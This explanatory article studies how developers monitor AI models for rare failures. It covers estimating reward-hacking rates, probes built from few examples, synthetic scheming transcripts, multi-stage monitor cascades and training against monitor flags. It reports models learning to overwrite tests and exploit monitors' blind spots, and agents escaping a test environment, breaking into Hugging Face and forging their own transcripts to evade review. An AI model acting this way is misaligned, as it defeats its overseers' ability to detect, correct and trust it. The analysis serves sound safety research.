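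The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on hacked solutions with the reasoning left out. When this donor model then wrote its own reasoning, the reasoning often led toward a hack. They gave the first few words of it to the subject model and let the subject finish. With p as the probability that the subject would have written those opening words unaided, and q as the probability that the donor would,

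estimated hack rate = average of (1 for a hack, 0 otherwise) × p / q

If an opening is a thousand times more likely to come from the donor than from the subject, a hack that follows it counts as a thousandth of a hack. This weighting gives the right estimate on average, but if the donor rarely produces the openings that normally lead the subject to hack, a sample of ordinary size will miss them and the estimate will be too low.

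EleutherAI compared the estimates with hack rates it measured by brute force, using up to 64 attempts per problem:

| Checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The first estimate is about 100,000 times too low. For a training run of 100,000 rollouts, about as long as Wong and colleagues' coding runs, it predicts 0.0003 hacks, while the measured rate predicts 29. The estimates became reasonable only when hacks were common enough to count directly, and even then some exceeded 100%.

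This happened because provoked hacks differ from natural ones. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning in 62.5% of natural hacks contained no word such as "exploit" or "cheat", compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. Early natural hacks looked accidental, while the donor's openings were deliberate from the start. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would probably catch more of the provoked hacks than of the early natural ones, so testing it on provoked hacks would make its recall look too high as well.

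The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The slope of the estimates over the first three checkpoints perfectly separated the kinds of hack that later exceeded a 10% rate from those that didn't. But this test had only 16 cases, and of the ten in which hacking stayed at or below 10%, eight came from models trained on unrelated data. EleutherAI taught the model it studied to hack by fine-tuning it on examples rather than by reinforcement learning, and it says the method still needs to be tested with reinforcement learning.

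*SimHack* (2026) studied 325 real reinforcement learning runs on coding tasks and found that when hacking takes off depends on the training recipe and chance as well as the model's initial tendency to hack. Even a perfect estimate of that tendency at the first checkpoint would therefore leave much of the timing uncertain.

Importance sampling has worked better for harmful answers to a fixed request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, did better still by blending a small model with a version of it that no longer refuses requests. They measured how often various blends complied with a harmful request and extrapolated the trend to the original model. Their method assumes that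 the less safe version fails in the same way as the original, only more often, and EleutherAI's early hacks show that this assumption can be false.

### Probes trained on a handful of failures

Some developers will have a few real failures and want to build a monitor from them. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained activation probes on 1 to 10 positive examples. One task was to use Gemma-2-9b's activations to detect spam emails. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it knows.

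Training on every available negative example (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) worked better than balancing the training data. Among the five best types of probe, it raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by an average of 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC advantage nearly vanished. The extra negatives also lowered recall by about 3 points on text-message spam, which the probes had not seen in training.

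Tyagi and Heimersheim then had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positives this way added 10 points of recall, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because the probes learned the style of the generated emails.

Spam is an easy concept for a language model, as the paper acknowledges, and the dishonest answers came from prompts designed to elicit them. Tyagi and Heimersheim could also measure recall because they had plenty of spare positives for the test set. A developer that trains on all three of its known failures has none left for testing. It can still set a threshold based on the false-positive rate, which requires only innocent cases, but it won't know what share of failures that threshold catches.

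### Synthetic examples of scheming

A developer who has no real failures can have AI models write synthetic ones. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) did this for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend while appearing to cooperate. They generated 2,000 transcripts, half of them benign, using two methods. In STRIDE, a single model wrote a whole transcript and revised it until another model judged it realistic. In Gloom, one model played an agent with a hidden goal and a second model simulated the computer the agent was using.

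Someone still has to check that an agent instructed to scheme actually did so. If the checker reads transcripts the same way the monitor does, it will discard the subtle cases that the monitor would miss, which reintroduces verification bias. Storf and colleagues therefore told the checker what the agent had been instructed to do, so it only had to confirm that the agent had done it.

The study used the synthetic transcripts to choose among 15 prompts and three AI models, then tested the chosen monitors on 7,500 transcripts of agents working in real software environments. Each monitor's score was its average recall over false-positive rates from 0 to 20%, and random guessing would score 10%. The monitor chosen with Gloom scored 85.3% and the one chosen with STRIDE scored 86.6%. Further tuning mostly didn't help, and some of it overfitted to quirks of the synthetic data. A monitor tuned on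 transcripts from the test environments scored only 81%, so it isn't clear that the synthetic data limited the monitors' performance.

These results are encouraging for choosing a monitor but offer little help in setting its threshold. A false-positive rate of 20% would mean about 20,000 false alarms a day in the running example, and an average over that range can hide poor recall at false-positive rates below 0.1%. The test schemers were also following a system prompt that gave each one a secret and clearly harmful task, such as adding a backdoor, and the researchers dropped the 49% of these runs in which the agent didn't complete it. A model that schemed of its own accord might choose something less blatant, or fail partway.

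### Do monitors carry over to natural hacks?

Many tests of transfer evaluate the monitor on another manufactured failure. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, for instance, trained its monitor on one model fine-tuned only on hacks and another fine-tuned on data without hacks, then tested it on models fine-tuned on mixtures of the two.

Wong and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained probes on failures from other sources and tested them on the hacks their model learned through reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained probes on hacks from three runs of the same task.

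| Task and hack | Training data from other sources | AUROC with that data | AUROC after training on the real hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: overwriting the tests | Deception, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Medical chat: agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis | Answers by a model instructed to be sycophantic | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Biographies: inventing facts | Labelled hallucinations | 0.68 | 0.92 |

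The medical probe is the closest test of whether prompted failures can substitute for natural ones, and it performed poorly. At a threshold that flagged 10.4% of innocent answers, it caught 18% of the hacks, a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. At a threshold that caught 75% of the hacks, it flagged 48% of innocent answers.

The probes trained on real hacks show that the model's internal activity contained a usable signal, so difficulty of detection alone doesn't explain the other probes' weak results. The hacks may still be hard to detect, since an AI judge that needed no training examples did only slightly better than those other probes on medical chat (AUROC 0.69) and slightly worse on biographies (0.66). The size of the gap between the two kinds of probe is less certain, because they had different test sets and the biography set for real hacks had only 93 cases.

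The coding probe's thresholds also transferred poorly to coding rollouts. Wong and colleagues set them on data from the probe's original sources, aiming for false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, but the actual rates on coding rollouts were 0.8%, 9.6% and 39.7%. In the running example, the 10% threshold would produce about 39,700 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. A developer can fix this without any known failures by resetting the threshold on innocent rollouts from the real task.

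Recall can't be corrected that way. The biography probe caught 68% of the hacks in the dataset used to set it up, but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking became common during training. Some of that drop may be evasion, since training used the probe's flags (a later section covers this).

The alternative is to deliberately produce natural hacks by training a spare copy of the model in an environment with an open loophole. *It's Just a Small Weapon* collected 526 hacks on one benchmark and 760 on the other from models trained this way. The smallest group, 232 hacks by a single model, would be enough to estimate recall to within six or seven percentage points if the hacks were independent. That estimate would apply to the kinds of hacks those environments allow, and a new loophole could still lead to hacks that the monitor rarely catches.

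## Checking in stages, from cheap detectors to human reviewers

So far, a single monitor has selected the cases that people read. In the example of 100,000 rollouts a day, the loose threshold catches 95 of the 100 true failures but mixes them with 9,990 false alarms. One remedy is to have a second monitor check the flagged cases before reviewers see them. In this setup, called a cascade, each stage passes only its suspect cases to the next, which is more accurate but more expensive to run.

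An ensemble, by contrast, runs every detector on every case and combines the results, for example by averaging scores. If an ensemble flags a case only when both of its detectors do, it produces the same flags as a cascade of the two, but it uses more computation because the second, more compute-intensive detector runs on every case. An ensemble can also flag a case when either detector does, which a cascade can't do because its second detector never runs on cases the first one cleared.

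Many bowel cancer screening programmes work as cascades. They test large numbers of healthy people for traces of blood in the stool and offer those who test positive a colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Colonoscopy is more accurate, but also expensive, unpleasant and slightly risky. The two tests tend to go wrong for different reasons. Bleeding haemorrhoids can cause a positive stool test, but a doctor doing a colonoscopy is unlikely to mistake them for a tumour. Repeating the stool test a week later would help much less, since the haemorrhoids might still be bleeding.

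### Multiplying the error rates

Write TPR₁ and FPR₁ for the first stage's true-positive and false-positive rates, and TPR₂ and FPR₂ for the second stage's rates on the cases that the first stage flagged. A case reaches the reviewers only if both stages flag it, so

overall TPR = TPR₁ × TPR₂

overall FPR = FPR₁ × FPR₂

In the example, the first stage catches 95% of failures and flags 10% of innocent rollouts. Add a second stage that catches 90% of the failures it receives and wrongly passes on 1% of the innocent rollouts:

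| | True failures | Innocent rollouts | Share that are true failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by stage one | 95 | 9,990 | 0.94% |
| Flagged by both stages | 85.5 | 99.9 | 46% |

The cascade catches 85.5% of failures and flags 0.1% of rollouts without failures. Each stage raises the prevalence of failures among the rollouts it passes to the next. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by the first stage's likelihood ratio of 9.5 and the second stage's ratio of 90 gives odds of about 0.86 to 1, or a 46% chance that a rollout flagged by both stages is a failure.

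The single monitor at its middle threshold caught about as many failures (85) but raised 5,080 flags, compared with the cascade's 185. A team that can read 300 rollouts a day could read all of the cascade's flags. Nearly half of those flags are true, so reviewers should also be less prone to the low-prevalence effect.

The two stages need different thresholds. The first can be loose because a false alarm there only means that the second stage reads one more rollout. The second stage's false alarms take up people's time, but it receives about 105 failure-free rollouts for each failure instead of 999. Its threshold can therefore be looser than if it read all the traffic with the same penalties for a miss and a false alarm.

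### When is a cascade worth the misses?

Suppose the first stage is practically free, an AI reviewer costs 10 cents per rollout and a person costs $10. If the second stage would have the same error rates on all rollouts as on those it receives, and people recognize every failure they read, the daily costs are:

| Arrangement | AI review | Human review | Total | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
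| Stage one, then people | $0 | $100,850 | $100,850 | 95 |
| Stage two on every rollout, then people | $10,000 | $10,890 | $20,890 | 90 |
| Both stages, then people | $1,009 | $1,854 | $2,863 | 85.5 |

The full cascade is by far the cheapest option, but it finds 4.5 fewer failures a day than having the AI reviewer read every rollout. Finding those extra failures would cost about $18,000, or $4,000 each. If a missed failure does more damage than that, the developer should have the AI reviewer read everything. The saving depends mostly on how much traffic the first stage clears. If the first stage had to send 40% of rollouts to the AI reviewer to catch enough failures, the AI review bill would fall only from $10,000 to $4,000.

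### When the stages share blind spots

The 46% depends on the second stage having a 1% false-positive rate on the innocent rollouts that the first stage flags. A developer is more likely to have measured that rate on ordinary innocent rollouts. The measured rate can be used here only if the two stages' false alarms are independent, meaning that the second stage is no more likely to flag an innocent rollout that the first stage flagged than any other innocent rollout.

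Independence is doubtful because the second stage receives the innocent rollouts that look most suspicious. An honest failure with messy code and an inflated test score may trigger both monitors for the same reason. In the extreme case, the first stage flags every innocent rollout that the second would flag. The 9,990 innocent rollouts sent to the second stage would then include all 999 that it would flag (1% of all innocent rollouts), so it would wrongly pass on 10% of those it receives. The reviewers would get about 1,085 flags, and only 8% would be true. The first stage would save computing costs, but it would not remove any of the false alarms that the second stage would have raised on its own.

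That would also undo the benefit for the team that can review 300 cases. If the team read 300 of the 1,085 flags at random, it would find about 24 failures, while the single monitor at its strict threshold finds 50 with 250 flags.

Even a weak correlation between the stages' false alarms matters. If ρ is that correlation, and FPR₂ is now the second stage's rate on all innocent rollouts, the share that both stages flag is

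FPR₁ × FPR₂ + ρ × √[FPR₁(1 − FPR₁) × FPR₂(1 − FPR₂)]

For the example, this gives:

| Correlation | False alarms reaching people | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 46% |
| 0.05 | 249 | 26% |
| 0.10 | 398 | 18% |
| 0.30 | 999 | 8% |

With these error rates, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.30. The damage is so large because two rare errors almost never coincide by chance, so a few mistakes with a shared cause outnumber those that coincide by chance.

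A cascade loses a failure when either stage misses it, so it loses the fewest when the stages' misses overlap. If the first stage misses 5 of 100 failures and the second would miss 10, the cascade catches 90 when the second stage's misses include the first's 5, an average of 85.5 when the misses are independent, and 85 when none overlap. An ensemble that flags a case when either detector flags it catches the most failures when the misses don't overlap.

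A developer can measure the right false-positive rate by running the second stage on verified innocent rollouts that the first stage has flagged. By the rule of three, 300 independent cases without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The first stage in the example flags almost 10,000 innocent rollouts a day, so they are easy to find, but people have to confirm that any the second stage also flags are innocent.

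### Misses at the first stage

A later stage can remove the first stage's false alarms but can't recover its misses. Even with a perfect second stage, the example cascade would catch at most 95 failures. The limit can be much lower when the failures change. The biography probe that Wong and colleagues tested caught only about 30% of invented facts as hacking became common during training. If that probe were the first stage and the second stage caught 90% of the invented facts passed to it, the cascade would catch about 27% of all invented facts.

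The later stages would not reveal this. Reviewers would see fewer flags and could mistake that for an improvement in the model's behavior.

A developer can guard against this by running several detectors side by side as the first stage and passing on any case that at least one of them flags. Suppose two detectors each catch 95% of failures and flag 10% of rollouts without failures. If both their misses and their false alarms were independent, together they would catch 99.75% of failures but also flag 19% of rollouts without failures. The AI reviewer would then have almost twice as much to read as with one detector. The two detectors also need to look for different signs, because two versions of the same probe would probably miss the same failures.

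### Probes that refer uncertain cases to larger models

Activation probes need the least extra compute of the candidates for a first stage, because they reuse internal activity that the monitored model has already computed. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They used GPT-4o to write the training examples and to label real conversations for the tests, and dropped those with ambiguous labels.

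The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, similar to medium-sized language models used as monitors, while using about a millionth of the compute. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probe and most of the language models are too inaccurate to use alone where a false alarm directly affects users. They suggest using a probe as a first filter with a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, where it catches far more high-stakes conversations. In the running example, such a filter would falsely flag 20,000 to 40,000 rollouts a day, which the next stage would have to check.

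Their own combined system ranks all conversations by probe score and sends those closest to the median, rather than the most suspicious ones, to a language model. It averages the two scores for these conversations and keeps the probe score for the rest. The multiplication rule doesn't apply to this design, because a conversation with a very high probe score can be flagged without a second check.

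For most language models, the combination did better than either part alone. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B run on every conversation did no better than a combination that ran it on only 40% of them. The exception was the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The combination could approach its performance with much less compute but could not beat it.

These results are evidence that the two kinds of monitor make different mistakes. Adding a small fine-tuned Gemma model improved the results even though that model alone performed worse than the probe, which could not happen if it repeated the probe's errors. Some of the probe's mistakes also look like ones a good reader would avoid. It rated a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". The two monitors' mistakes may still be correlated,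 though. The comparison also used AUROC, which is a poor guide to performance at the very low false-positive rates that matter when failures are rare.

The routing rule is also a poor fit for rare failures. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the uncertain ones ranked near the middle. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the middle would consist almost entirely of ordinary cases that would not be flagged anyway. A developer would have to move the band of referred cases close to the top of the ranking to catch the doubtful ones. McKenzie and colleagues found that the median rule worked more consistently than sending the highest- and lowest-scoring cases, but they tested this on data where the two classes were equally common.

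Developers can also choose the thresholds for all the stages together. Hua and colleagues apply the Neyman-Pearson rule to a set of monitors to catch as many failures as possible within a budget that covers both monitoring and intervention.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built a cascade to detect users who ask Google's models for help with cyberattacks. A probe first scores each prompt. The system clears the prompt if the score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. Prompts in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that decides alone. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

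For a true failure, the chance of a flag is therefore

overall TPR = (share of failures above the upper threshold) + (share in between) × TPR₂

and the same formula with innocent prompts gives the overall FPR. If the upper threshold is so high that no case exceeds it, this becomes the ordinary two-stage cascade. A lower upper threshold saves computing and protects some failures from a mistaken second opinion, but nothing checks the false alarms above it. When only one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, most flags above the upper threshold will be wrong unless an attack is at least 999 times as likely as a harmless prompt to score that high.

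Kramár and colleagues set the probe's threshold by counting a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as much as a percentage point of misses, which makes the break-even slope in the cost rule 10. This weighting treats a miss as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and about 10,000 times as bad if one in 100,000 is. Working out how bad one miss is relative to one false alarm therefore requires an estimate of how common attacks are.

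The table compares the probe they selected with Flash reading every prompt.

| Test prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, ordinary | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short, harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long, ordinary | False alarm | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts with an attack | Miss | 3.0% | 6.1% |
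| Attacks spread over several turns | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that an AI model disguised | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

In the paper's main results, Flash has a lower weighted error than the selected probe (2.04% against 2.64%), so the paper's description of its improved probes as "comparable" to language models is more accurate than its claim that they are better. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash.

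Combining the probe with Flash, with about 8% of prompts sent to Flash, gave a lower weighted error than using either alone. One cascade beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Reading 8% of prompts of average length would cost about a twelfth as much as reading all of them, so the cheaper cascade must have sent Flash fewer or shorter prompts. Past some point, sending more prompts to Flash raised the error again, which suggests that the probe is right about some prompts that Flash gets wrong. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

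The results on harmless security questions show how two stages can share false alarms. Both classifiers flag these questions far more often than ordinary prompts. If 2% of harmless prompts were security questions and the classifiers' mistakes were independent within each kind of prompt, the probe would flag 0.82% of all harmless prompts and Flash would flag 0.58%. Multiplying these overall rates gives an estimate of 0.0047% flagged by both. Calculating the overlap for each kind of prompt and then combining the results gives 0.021%, more than four times as many, because most of the shared false alarms come from the security questions. A developer monitoring for reward hacking could similarly underestimate shared false alarms by measuring each stage's average rate on a mixture of honest successes and honest failures and then multiplying the averages.

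Prompt length is a particular problem for the first stage. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. A probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks hidden in them, because the harmless text diluted the signal. Another probe took the highest score at any position from each of 20 detectors and added them up. It caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts, since each extra token was another chance of a false alarm. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which largely avoids both problems.

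It remains weak against disguised attacks, missing 42% of them. In a cascade, such an attack escapes if the disguise pushes the probe's score below the lower threshold, even if Flash would have recognized it. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. (Anthropic also uses two-stage classifiers against misuse, which a later section covers.)

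### OpenAI's four layers

Both of these systems look for dangerous content in what users write, but a first stage for reward hacking has to detect something in the model's own behavior. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it using little enough compute to run in real time. If the signal reflects a model's awareness that it is cheating, such probes may be weaker on hacks that the model finds by accident. EleutherAI's early natural hacks, which often looked accidental, would be a good test.

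OpenAI uses a cascade to monitor its internal agents. In March, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described an earlier version that had one automated stage. After each session, GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed the agent's reasoning and tool use and sent suspicious cases to people. Because the review came after the session, it could uncover misbehavior but not stop it.

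By October 2026, OpenAI had four automated layers, followed by a human response:

| Layer | OpenAI's name for it |
|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes |
| 1 | Model-based reviewer |
| 2 | Investigative agent |
| 3 | Automated investigation |

According to *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring*, the probes inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and escalate worrying signals. An investigation can therefore start while the agent is still working, which fits OpenAI's stated aim of letting people intervene before an incident gets worse.

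Adding layers removes more false alarms but creates more chances to dismiss a real failure. If each of four layers passed on 95% of the failures it received, 81% would reach a person. At 90% per layer, 66% would. One layer's detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the whole system alerts anyone. The most useful figure is the share of failures that reach a person in time, reported with the number of false alarms that reach people.

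The odds of detection are better for long incidents, which give the monitors many opportunities to catch something. If the full cascade had only a 10% chance of catching each harmful action, and each detection were independent, it would catch at least one of 50 actions 99.5% of the time. But an agent that uses the same disguise throughout could evade every check in the same way.

### Would the monitors have caught the Hugging Face break-in?

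The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 began when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' true capabilities. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the company's claim that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the early activity and "paged our security team more than a day before" the break-in.

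Henry uses the claim to answer a physicist who had cited the incident as proof that monitoring doesn't work, which is fair because the monitoring wasn't running at the time. But the claim is weak evidence of how well the monitor performs. It concerns one incident, which OpenAI already knew about when it made the assessment, and catching one failure out of one is compatible at the 95% level with a true-positive rate as low as 5%. The claim also means little without a false-alarm rate measured at the same threshold, since a monitor that paged the security team every hour would have caught the agents too.

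Henry also points to a weakness that several layers could share, since the agents had researched how to forge or delete their own transcripts. METR found that agents had successfully made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out that it had missed better forgeries. If OpenAI's upper layers all rely on the same transcript, one good forgery could mislead all of them. Layers that use the same AI model would also share its weaknesses. For example, two reviewers built on GPT-5.6 Sol might both show its tendency to adopt the agent's point of view.

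Activation probes score a model's internal activations rather than its transcript, so a forged transcript wouldn't directly affect their scores. Henry argues for this kind of monitoring but acknowledges Google DeepMind's view that most tools for interpreting models struggle with long, complex tasks. If a probe is the first stage of a strict cascade, the next reviewer can still be fooled by a forged transcript and clear a rollout that the probe correctly flagged, and the case then never reaches a person. The developer could let rollouts with the highest probe scores bypass the automated reviewers, as in the two-threshold design for Gemini, and accept that people would have to handle the false alarms among them.

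### Sampling what the cascade clears

OpenAI evaluates its system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the monitors) and audits of current internal traffic. Recorded incidents are subject to verification bias, and simulated attacks may not resemble natural failures, so audits that include cleared cases are an important check.

In the two-stage example, the cascade leaves 14.5 failures among about 99,815 unflagged rollouts. As with the single monitor, a random 5% sample of one day's unflagged rollouts would contain less than one failure on average. Over 30 days, the samples would contain about 22 failures if the model and the monitors did not change.

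The cascade's own records can make the search more efficient. The unflagged rollouts fall into two groups:

| Cleared by | Rollouts | Failures | Failures expected in a sample of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one | 89,915 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Stage two | 9,900 | 9.5 | 4.8 |

Auditors would find about 17 times as many failures by reading 5,000 rollouts that stage two cleared as by reading 5,000 that stage one cleared. If they sample the two groups at different rates, they have to weight the misses to account for the difference, as Pinterest does.

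Reviewers still need to read some of the rollouts that stage one cleared. If a new kind of hack reduced stage one's recall from 95% to 30%, stage one would clear 70 of every 100 failures instead of 5, while stage two would clear only 3. An audit of only the rollouts that stage two cleared would find fewer misses than before, even though the cascade would be missing most failures.

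## What false alarms cost when training acts on them

When a flag goes to a reviewer, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. A developer can also let flags act on a model while it is still learning, and then a false alarm can change what the model learns. The damage depends on the response:

| Response to a flag | Effect on an innocent rollout |
|---|---|
| Discard the rollout | The model learns nothing from it |
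| Penalize it | The model becomes less likely to do similar work |
| Send it to a stronger check | None if the check clears it, apart from the cost of the check |
| Repair the task | None, but someone looks for a loophole that may not exist |
| Stop the run | Training halts for every rollout until someone investigates |

### One wrong flag in a group of 16

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the model makes several attempts at each prompt, and training compares them with one another. Each attempt gets an advantage:

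advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

In Wong and colleagues' coding task, a correct solution earned 3.5 in total and a failed attempt that compiled earned 0.5. If 4 of 16 honest attempts succeed and the other 12 compile but fail, the mean reward is 1.25. Each correct solution then has an advantage of +2.25 and each failure has −0.75, before dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows what happens to one of these attempts if the monitor wrongly flags it.

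| Innocent rollout | No flag | Discarded | Penalized by 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | +2.25 | 0 | −0.56 |
| Honest failure | −0.75 | 0 | −3.56 |

A wrong penalty makes training discourage a correct solution as if it had failed, and discourage an honest failure almost five times as strongly as it otherwise would. The reward covers the whole rollout, so the algorithm can't isolate the lines of code that triggered the penalty. If a monitor often flags correct programs that define helper functions, for example, the model will learn to avoid helper functions. Random wrong penalties do less harm because they affect all styles of honest code equally and mostly add noise.

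When the monitor wrongly discards an attempt, the model can't learn from that attempt, though the discard doesn't push the model in any direction. If only one of 16 attempts solves a hard problem and the monitor discards it, the other 15 all have the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### Discarding compared with penalizing

Wong and colleagues tested both responses twice, in a preliminary experiment in December 2025 and a larger one in November 2026. In the December experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps of 256 rollouts, with the same test-overwriting loophole and three runs per setting. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. Without a monitor, it discovered the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps. By the end, about 79% of its answers on new problems were hacks, and another 14% solved the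 problem but overwrote the tests anyway. A model trained without the loophole hardly ever did either.

The table shows how many runs learned to hack when training acted on a monitor's flags.

| Monitor | Discarding | Penalizing |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Activation probe | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| AI judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

With perfect labels, discarding and penalties both left the model better at coding than training without any loophole did. Discarding still let a little hacking through (0.9% of answers). The researchers also simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Including these simulations, four runs with discarding and one with penalties ended with more than 20% hacking.

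At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with discarding solved 2.3 percentage points more coding problems than models trained with penalties (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). Less accurate monitors did more damage under either response. The AI judge caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks but had low accuracy overall, and the models trained with it learned noticeably less.

When flagged rollouts are discarded, false alarms also increase the influence of every hack the monitor misses. Suppose 10 hacks in a batch of 256 escape the monitor. They make up 4% of the batch if nothing is discarded, but 9% of what remains if the monitor discards 150 of the other rollouts. In the probe run that failed, the monitor came to discard more than half of the rollouts.

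### Why a less accurate monitor did better

The most surprising result was that runs hacked less with the less accurate monitor. When training penalized rollouts that the probe flagged, the probe classified only 80% of rollouts correctly, yet no run learned to hack. With the 90% accurate simulated monitor, one of three runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%.

This is partly because accuracy measures different things in the two cases. A run contained 51,200 rollouts, and with the probe penalty at most three were hacks. The probe's accuracy was therefore almost exactly one minus its false-positive rate, and it does not measure the share of hacks the probe would catch. The probe wrongly flagged about 20% of innocent rollouts, or about 10,000 per run. The simulated monitor was designed to miss one hack in ten.

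The monitor missed enough hacks that training favored hacking over honest failure on problems the model couldn't solve. A hack earned a reward of 3.5 if the monitor missed it and 0.5 after the penalty if the monitor caught it. With 10% of hacks missed, the average reward for hacking was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure.

The probe may also have flagged the steps that lead up to hacking, such as failed attempts to overwrite the tests. Those flags would count as false alarms under the strict definition of a hack, but penalizing the attempts would discourage hacking before it succeeded. The researchers thought this possible but did not establish it. With three runs per setting, a difference of one run could easily be due to chance.

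The same arithmetic gives a general condition. Let s be the share of honest attempts that succeed and P the penalty. A hack earns 3.5 − P × TPR on average, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − P × FPR. Honest work pays better when

P × (TPR − FPR) > 3 × (1 − s)

With the simulated 90% monitor, a solve rate of 35% and a penalty of 3.0, an honest attempt earns an average reward of 1.25, compared with 0.8 for a hack. On problems that the model solves less than 20% of the time, hacking earns more. Raising the penalty above 3.75 would make honest attempts earn more even on problems the model never solves, but each false alarm would then do more harm.

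The condition for deterrence doesn't depend on how common hacking is, so a monitor can deter hacking even when nearly all its flags are false, as they are early in a training run. But when hacks are rare, almost every penalty falls on honest work.

For the three thresholds in the earlier example, the gap between TPR and FPR is 0.50 (strict), 0.80 (middle) and 0.85 (loose). At a solve rate of 35%, the penalty would have to exceed about 3.9 at the strict threshold, 2.4 at the middle one and 2.3 at the loose one. The strict threshold with a large penalty hardly ever penalizes honest work, but it works only if the monitor misses hacks at random. If the monitor always misses a particular kind of hack, that kind earns the full 3.5 however large the penalty is. A looser threshold that catches more kinds of hack is safer, even though it penalizes honest rollouts more often.

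### Ten runs instead of three

The November 2026 experiment used ten runs per setting and 400 steps. In most runs that penalized outputs flagged by a probe or an AI judge, the model still learned to hack. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy prevented hacking at least as well as the probe and the judge.

The December probe was trained on examples of the same kinds of hack. The new comparison used the probe trained on deception and similar behavior, which caught 51% of hacks and had a false-positive rate of 9.6% on coding rollouts, a gap of 0.41. The simulated 70% monitor catches 70% of hacks and flags 30% of innocent rollouts, so its gap is almost the same (0.40). Since the simulated monitor did at least as well, the probe's operating point before training can't explain its failure. The difference is that the simulated monitor's errors were random, so the model could not learn to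 exploit them.

A probe trained on real hacks from the same environment did suppress hacking. The December result therefore seems to hold for a monitor already trained on the hack, which is of little help to a developer facing a new hack.

Two AI monitors with nearly the same operating point can have quite different effects once training acts on their flags. Used as judges, Qwen3 235B caught 67.3% of hacks with a false-positive rate of 3.5%, and GLM 5.1, a more capable model, caught 67.0% with a rate of 4.2%. The small model solved 19.4% of problems after training against GLM, compared with 12.7% after training against Qwen.

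Even a monitor without errors could fail if its definition of a hack was too narrow. When training discarded every hack using perfect labels, 4 of the 10 runs still learned to hack. The labels counted a rollout as a hack only if overwriting the tests made a wrong solution pass. Rollouts that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training, where they earned full reward and reinforced overwriting the tests.

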